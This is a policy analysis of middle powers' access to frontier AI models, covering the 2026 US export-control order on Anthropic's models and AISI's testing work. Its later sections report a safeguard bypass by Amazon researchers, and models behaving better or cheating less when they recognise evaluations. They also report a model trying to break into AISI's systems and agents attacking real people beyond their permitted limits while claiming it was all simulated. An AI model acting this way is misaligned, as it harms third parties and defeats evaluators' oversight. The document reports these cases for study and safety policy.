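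Middle powers also have companies to protect. Chatham House notes that France and Canada substantially back their own developers, Mistral and Cohere. France took part in the network's second exercise, which tested two models, one of them Mistral's. Singapore ran the tests, and there is no sign that France influenced them. A permanent institute that depended on French money would face the same conflict of interest whenever it tested a Mistral model.

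Bargaining strains a coalition more than testing does. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a middle-power alternative to American and Chinese technology viable only if its members agree on standards for buying and using AI, so they can combine their purchasing power. A coalition that bargained for test access would need similar discipline, because a developer could offer one member early access or a new data centre in return for a separate deal. Such terms can be attractive, as the United Arab Emirates showed when it gained privileged access to American AI by aligning itself with the United States.

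Supporters reply that a coalition can be small. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain influence through trusted partnerships built on complementary strengths. Chatham House expects small groups, such as a few Nordic countries, to coordinate more easily than the EU. A smaller group would have less to bargain with and would cost each member more. Five countries sharing an institute the size of AISI would pay £13.2 million each.

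Countries can also share a test without agreeing on what to do about the result. Two health ministries might accept the same finding that a model marks four in every hundred urgent letters as routine. One might stop using the model, while the other might keep it because its overworked clerks had been missing six in every hundred. This argument is persuasive for testing, where members of a coalition need a common method more than a common policy. It is much weaker for negotiating with a developer, because a threat to stop buying works only if the members act together. A cautious country would therefore want the right to keep the shared data and tools, and some trained staff of its own, in case the coalition broke up.

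## Whether access can be cut off

How much a country should spend on its own testers depends partly on how likely it is to lose access to foreign models. This risk was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to American AI twice. In June it cut off foreign customers, and in September it reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Both restrictions ended within weeks, so both supporters and critics of national control can cite them.

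### The June export-control order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and agencies look for security flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

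After the US government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. Blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Texas would have counted as a foreign person, as did Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company needed to know each user's nationality but had no reliable way to verify it in real time. Anthropic therefore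 disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that a foreigner receives, but a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using that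 ground to require a licence for every foreigner.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the department had issued the order without a review by other agencies and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tried could reproduce the code for exploiting the single flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also says researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

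Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. All of these partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about nineteen days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

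The restored service included a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models, rapid warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The announcement included no similar promise to foreign governments.

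SC Magazine UK attributes Fable's return to a new system for verifying nationality, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention. If Anthropic does have such a system, it could obey another order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would then have much less reason to press for a quick settlement.

### What customers and governments lost

Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier, so buying through a different platform gave no protection. Some businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually without any contractual remedy. Legion, a legal technology start-up whose developers in Canada lost access, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's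 legal powers.

The damage was limited, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations can have depended on it heavily. If the health ministry had switched to Fable 5 on 10 June, it could have gone back to an older Anthropic model, preferably after rechecking that model against the ministry's 2,000 sorted letters. An order covering every model from one developer would have done far more harm.

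Governments lost access too. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away within days. When the controls ended, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get it back. Chatham House also says the restrictions shut out foreign AI safety institutes.

AISI was in a better position than most because it had tested both models before their launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, records a minister saying that Britain had used this early access to identify risks and advise companies. The minister would say little about the order, except that Britain was in touch with the US government and watching closely.

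### The interruption of British testing

AISI's early access had been unusually good. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly added that similar American organisations had received access. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to extend access in the US and abroad as quickly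 as possible.

Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

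A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it let partners have the models. The official also said the government did this "because they're American companies", and called the practice a standing policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason is plausible. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous until somebody repairs them, and each organisation that holds the model is another place it could leak from. But AISI had received at least three earlier models before their general release, and the US government had not publicly objected. The official's account of a standing policy fits that history only if American testers had finished with those models before AISI received them.

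The order of testing matters because the time before a release is short. According to its 2024 figures, AISI needs two to four weeks for automated and tailored tests. The June executive order provides for developers to give the American government a model at most 30 days before release. If American testers went before AISI, they would have to finish within 2 to 16 days to leave it enough time. If they used all 30 days, AISI would not get the model until the day of its public release.

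Britain's public response was restrained. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. By October the government was preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and would let developers give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic made no immediate comment. AISI has since tested new models from both companies, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Those tests are better evidence that cooperation has resumed than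 the press reports are.

Public evidence about this second episode is much thinner than for June, when Anthropic described the order in detail and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Several points remain unconfirmed:

- whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to, or for reasons of its own;
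- whether OpenAI complied with the request, and which of the September models AISI missed;
- why the administration changed its mind, and whether it attached conditions;
- whether the new policy covers institutes in other countries.

### Three kinds of loss

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access to frontier models by who needs it: governments, independent evaluators, and defenders who use the models to repair their own systems. The 2026 episodes suggest that access can also be divided by what a country can lose.

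**Three kinds of loss and whether they have happened**

| What a country loses | Has it happened? | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes. Fable 5 was unavailable for about nineteen days; some foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 | The country has no use of the model to supervise, but investigators cannot rerun it |
| Early access for testers | Yes, for Mythos 5.1; reportedly for other models | Testers learn about a new danger late, or from somebody else |
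| A safety tool that runs on a foreign model | Yes, in cyber defence; no AI supervisor appears to have reported such a loss | Other systems stay in use without their usual check |

When a country loses access to a model, supervisors mainly lose the chance to investigate its errors. Suppose the ministry's model had misfiled a letter about chest pain on 11 June. An investigator could not have rerun Fable 5 until July, and by then the service would have had a different filter. That filter probably doesn't affect patients' letters, but the investigator would have to check.

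Early access is easier to lose without the public noticing, because the product may stay on sale. AISI could then test it like any other customer, with black-box access and the developer's filters on. AISI could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. British companies still had reason to worry, since someone who stole or misused the model could use it to attack them.

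Restoring a tester's early access also undoes less of the harm than restoring a customer's access to a product. A customer who gets a model back after three weeks can carry on working. But by the time of the reported reversal on 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days, and AISI had lost its chance to examine the model before launch. Testing after launch can still find faults, but the results come too late to inform the decision to release.

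The third kind of loss can arise when one AI system checks another. The health ministry might sort letters with one company's model and use Fable 5 to re-read a sample for mistakes. The June order would have stopped the checking but not the sorting. Unless the ministry had noticed at once and assigned clerks to check the letters, it would have relied on unchecked sorting.

Cyber defenders lost a tool of this kind in June. The directive covered defenders in partner countries. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter in which security experts asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls. They argued that other models could also find flaws and write working exploits. If so, attackers could keep using those models while many defenders had to change tools.

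Testing institutes face the same risk if they use foreign models to score answers. A replacement scorer can give different marks to the same answers, as the joint test of AI agents showed. An institute that lost its usual scorer partway through a study might have to re-mark every answer.

### The case that dependence is dangerous

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the events of June that a government can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order, without giving notice, publishing its criteria or exempting allies. They add that other governments should not expect the precedent to stay confined to one company. Ordinary continuity plans offer little help, because they assume that the supplier has failed and will try to recover. In June the supplier was working normally, but the law stopped it from serving its customers.

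The missing exemption for allies is striking because an earlier American policy had one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on AI exports that sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May and did not replace it, so in June 2026 allies had no preferential status to invoke.

In late June OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. They add that China could restrict future models from its own companies, so a country that switches to Chinese suppliers may depend on China's government instead.

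The June order was worded to restrict foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart, and American organisations came first once the department began making exceptions. This weakens the more generous interpretation offered by a member of the House of Lords, that Washington had found a security flaw and used the law available to it. The member saw no hidden agenda because American companies lost the models as well.

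Another reply is that export controls on software do not last. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the comparison but point out that a control can do harm for months or years before it fails. The comparison also fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could keep using it, whereas Fable's customers could not copy the model.

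The events of September give some support to Woodward and Rogoyski's prediction that governments would reuse the power to restrict access. Within weeks of their August study, the White House had reportedly asked for models to be kept from an ally's testers, which required no new legal order. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, had made a similar prediction in the June debate, and so wanted Britain to train its own model. But AISI could not have learned anything about Mythos 5.1 from a British model.

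### The case that access returns

The same dates can be read more reassuringly. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and AISI's early access resumed in the autumn. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that governments face intense commercial pressure when they restrict access. Most countries can manage without a new product for three weeks, particularly if the previous version still works.

Commercial interest probably explains much of what happened in June. Anthropic wanted its customers back, built the new filter within two weeks and offered the government closer cooperation. Even so, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic and the government still had other disputes, including one over military use of its models.

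There is less evidence that being a US ally helped. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but reports in June indicated that the Trump administration would not heed the British appeal, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). RUSI found that a G7 meeting attended by Trump, European leaders and Anthropic's chief executive reached no firm conclusion on access. Diplomacy may have helped more in October. The reported reversal came less than three weeks after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York on 22 September, but the timing is weak evidence because neither government has publicly linked the two.

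Commercial interest also protects customers better than it protects testers. Anthropic lost sales every day that Fable 5 was unavailable. When AISI missed Mythos 5.1, the company lost a careful outside test and perhaps some goodwill, but no large source of income. A developer might even save time by leaving a tester out. The reassuring reading is therefore fairly convincing for a health ministry that buys a popular product, but much less so for an institute that needs to see the next model before launch.

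### An agreement that survives a dispute

A binding access agreement would do more to settle whether access can be cut off than either side's interpretation of the events of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent countries negotiate standing assurances like those governments use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for a breach. They also want developers to build systems that can keep serving allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure if general access is cut off.

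A commercial contract alone cannot secure access. The University of Surrey, summarising the study, advises countries to negotiate guarantees between governments instead. Even if Anthropic had promised the health ministry uninterrupted service, it would still have had to obey the June order. RUSI notes that Microsoft has gone further than most companies by promising to go to court if a government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit could eventually overturn such an order, but it is very unlikely to do so within 90 minutes.

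The agreement would need terms for supervision that ordinary customers do not need. It could name AISI and other institutes as permitted recipients and let them test a model at the same time as the American government, with a fixed minimum period before release. It should also let them keep using a model during a general suspension, because that is when a government most needs to know whether the alleged danger is real. In return, the United States could reasonably demand secure computers, vetted staff and a ban on passing the model to anyone else.

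American law could settle a smaller part of the question. A ruling for Legion might establish that the Commerce Department has no power over remote access, although the court may have little left to decide now that the controls have ended. Congress could also grant that power expressly by passing the pending bill. Neither outcome would stop the White House from making another informal request, which a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find hard to refuse.

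Even a signed agreement would be tested only when the two governments were in dispute. Most such agreements allow exceptions for national security, the reason Washington gave in June. The best evidence that an agreement works would be American developers continuing to send new models to AISI on time during a serious dispute, for example over trade or technology. AISI could make this easy to check by publishing when it received each model it tests and when the developer released it.

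## How well a national institute can test models it did not build

Early access to a model is useful only if testers can find something important in the time they have. The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably offers the most public evidence on whether they can. It builds no frontier models, but it has studied more than 30 built by others and published many of its results.

### From agreement to report

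AISI has no power to demand a model, so it needs the developer's agreement to test one before release. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models with the institute before deployment, according to an article from CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations.

AISI explained in 2024 that its testers decide what to look for by starting from a possible harm and working back to a task they can give the model. If they are worried about inexperienced criminals, they write requests as a beginner would, perhaps copying them from recorded sessions with real beginners. Government testers have an advantage here because they can use national security information that developers lack.

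The developer supplies the model, sometimes before it is final, and may switch off its safeguards so that testers can measure its full capabilities. The testers start with automated tests. Another AI model marks the open-ended answers against a scoring guide written by subject experts, and the testers calibrate its marks against those of human experts. If a result is worrying, specialists test the model by hand, which is slower. They may take it through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets.

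Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability. They reword requests, give the model software tools, or train it further on one kind of task. They develop these methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because a model tuned to the scored tasks would look more capable than it is. Testers then need something to compare the scores with. A model's score of 60% on a set of laboratory questions is much more alarming if trained biologists average 55% than if they average 95%.

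Finally, AISI reports weaknesses to the developer, which can repair them before launch, but AISI may not publish its results until later. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI could have used the findings before launch, but the health ministry could not have read them until the model had been on sale for nearly two weeks.

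### Weaknesses fixed before release

AISI's clearest success was its testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. CEPA also says AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

These findings suggest that developers' own testing misses a good deal that outsiders can find. It is harder to judge how much safer the repairs made GPT-5, because only a second round of testing would show whether similar attacks still worked.

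A single outside tester is also unlikely to find everything. METR specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves and operate on their own, while Apollo Research specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

### The December 2026 test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

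The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had still broken into it without human help. The table also gives the run counts, times and costs that Constantin reported.

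**Results on Zero Energy**

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a 74% rate would be a large improvement since April, when the best model finished a much easier network less than a third of the time.

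The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, because an attacker might bypass them or steal the model. But the lack of defenders made the test easier than a real attack, and the setup error was a flaw. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

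The test mainly confirmed what OpenAI had already concluded when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability at launch. Other governments gain more from the test than OpenAI does because they no longer have to rely on the company's own rating.

Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, which almost any government could afford. The main expense was five months of specialist work on a test that the Astra models beat the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, so an institute has to keep paying for harder tests.

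### Testing without the developer's consent

Without an agreement, an institute can still test open-weight models, and any hosted model for which the developer will sell it an ordinary account.

Public testers can work quickly, as they did with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the release. The weights were not yet due, so the institutes probably tested the hosted version.

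According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent software flaws into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed every step in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

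According to the assessment, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The comparison has weaknesses. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so customers would get less help from them than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark, which leaves a wide margin of error. One success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

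In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI's December update, reports that this estimate has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, released in June. The lag was therefore four months, or five if measured to the release of Kimi's weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

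A country that lost access to every closed model could still obtain a capable open-weight one. Its institute could examine the weights, and its cyber defenders could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to help fend off OpenAI's agents.

But a few months can make a great difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in late June, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in November. A country that could then test only open-weight models would have had no direct way to discover how much more dangerous the newest closed models had become.

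It could still learn this from another country's published tests and use the lag to plan. If the gap holds, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on cyber tasks should appear between about March and June 2027. This rough forecast depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. It also covers only cyber tasks, so a biosecurity agency should not assume it has the same four to seven months.

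Tests of an open-weight model also cannot replace tests of a particular closed product. If the health ministry still used a foreign hosted model to sort its letters, tests of Kimi K3 would reveal nothing about a hidden trigger in the hosted model. Findings on an open-weight model can lead to better defences but not to a recall.

### Models that recognise tests

Both closed and open models may behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

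A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this suspicion with tools that read the model's internal activity, and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little estimate of how, or how much, the behaviour changed. An outside tester with black-box access could not have made even Anthropic's measurement, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

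A small experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to do so, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the same thing happened in a national institute's tests, the testers would see about a fifth of the cheating that occurs in real use.

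This problem affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. A model cannot break into a well-defended network just by recognising a test, so Zero Energy is good evidence of what the Astra models can do. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of inability, since the model may not have used its full ability. Good behaviour during a test is even weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

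Cheating can make a model's score too high. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, but treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. In one test, which the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Limits on access and time

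AISI does not get the same access from every developer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), a team at the institute, placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The team could read the full reasoning text of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a Claude model did something odd, the testers could look for an explanation in its reasoning, but they had less evidence for explaining GPT-5's behaviour.

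METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, using the model's API and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For a broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment that used much more internal information, which suggests that the first one was missing a lot of information.

Reasoning text may also become less useful to the testers who can read it. AISI researchers have tracked the warning signs in pre-release tests since the institute's May study of oversight. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

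Some faults appear only after long use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider use by agents inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged later, during monitored internal use. Outside testers face the same difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took nearly two days, so a team with four days could repeat such a run only once after changing something.

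### AISI's security incident

Deep tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Its investigation found that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI (2026) called the incident serious, though it knew of no resulting harm.

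Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, about one in five. If those 43 were among the 122 runs, only one of the other 79 was affected.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that block harmful cyber activity. It says it had not told the agents to stay off the open internet and could not monitor the test as it ran. The task was also nearly impossible, which may have led the agents to try unusual methods.

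Under the changes that followed, staff must justify internet access, monitoring should block actions outside the test's limits as they happen, and test designers should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated settings suggest that clearer instructions help a great deal. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports behaviour outside the permitted limits in 60 of 499 samples, but in only two of 500 when the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use. At that rate, an institute that ran 5,000 samples would still see about 20 violations, so it would need technical barriers as well.

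The incident also complicates the problem of test recognition. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to recreate the July test, in which the targets were real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without a valid basis, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The AISI team therefore advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

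The incident strengthens the case for limiting how many institutes run dangerous-capability tests. But AISI detected the problem itself, published a report within a week and learned something important about Mythos 5, which Anthropic then investigated separately. A country that wants to run its own tests should budget for live monitoring.

### A smaller institute

Most countries would have to do this with much less money. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or between £5 million and £6 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's budget. AISI spends roughly £660,000 a year per member of technical staff, including computing and all other costs. At that rate, Canada's initial budget would pay for eight or nine technical staff, compared with more than 100 at AISI.

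The published record shows a similar gap, since Canada has no documented model runs in the international network's joint exercises.

A Canadian team of eight or nine could hardly have built Zero Energy, but it could run it. AISI would have to share the test, which is sensitive, and OpenAI would have to supply a model with the safeguards off. OpenAI has less reason to supply one to Canada than to Britain, whose institute won developers' trust partly by hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories.

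A country's wealth and size alone do not determine how well its institute can test models. Singapore has far fewer people than Canada, yet it ran models in all three joint exercises. A small institute can also do useful work that AISI is unlikely to do for it, such as testing open-weight models in its country's languages or checking products that hospitals there are about to buy.

### Which of the five tasks institutes perform

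Even AISI, with all its resources, mostly carries out one of the five supervisory tasks.

**AISI's part in the five tasks**

| Task | What AISI does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tests frontier models before and after release, mainly for severe risks | Most tests of particular uses, such as sorting patients' letters |
| Watch | Studies monitoring methods and watches agents in its own tests | Watching models in daily use |
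| Restrict | Reports weaknesses that developers can fix | Setting the limits on a product |
| Stop | Stops its own tests | Withdrawing a model or switching off a service |
| Investigate | Investigates incidents in its own tests | Most failures at hospitals, companies and public bodies |

The biggest gap is in monitoring models after they are released. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that pre-release evaluation is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It would put more weight on gradual release, live data from models in use, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether a model may continue to operate.

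A national institute could start by running the same tests on popular products every month, which would not require private data. If an update made a model worse at recognising urgent letters, the institute might notice before most hospitals using it did. The tests would still miss faults that appear only in real work. To find those, the institute would need logs from developers or reports from organisations such as the health ministry.

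### Evidence that testing changes outcomes

AISI has shown that it can find weaknesses, but this may not make AI safer, because developers might have found and fixed them without its help.

A public record of fixes would be the most direct evidence. For each weakness, AISI could publish when it told the developer, whether the developer already knew, what the developer changed, and whether the attack still worked when AISI tried it again. It could leave out details that would help attackers. If OpenAI fixed twelve weaknesses in a model but had already known about ten of them, AISI would deserve clear credit for two fixes, and perhaps some credit for pressing the company to make the other ten.

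A developer might also delay or change a release because of an outside finding. OpenAI gave a different reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model had fallen short of the company's own standards.

Researchers could count the serious faults found in the months after each model's launch and see whether models that AISI had not tested before release had more. Mythos 5.1 alone would prove little, partly because few organisations could use it and find its faults. Even with more cases, the comparison would be misleading if developers held back the models that worried them most.

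Testing can also change what people outside the AI companies do. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If hospitals that did so then suffered fewer successful attacks than similar hospitals that did not, AISI's test would have protected patients even if OpenAI had not changed its model.

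## What powers public supervisors have and who holds them to account

When AISI finds a dangerous weakness in a model, it tells the developer, who decides whether to fix it. Most public testers are in the same position. In their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found eleven with a public body that evaluates AI. Only one of those bodies, the European Union's AI Office, has the legal power to act on what it finds.

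### The law in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for anything on general-purpose AI adopted by 30 July 2026, and did not accept summaries or news reports as evidence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The search produced 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When the team searched an area completely and found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding.

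Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are binding, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves.

The study's abstract describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty. Even if the Korean duty counts, the South Korean institute that evaluates AI has no power to enforce it.

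Written law does not fully show what governments can get companies to do. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often have their strongest powers, and it does not measure whether a body has enough staff or money. Its framework draws partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to do well.

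### The EU's AI Office

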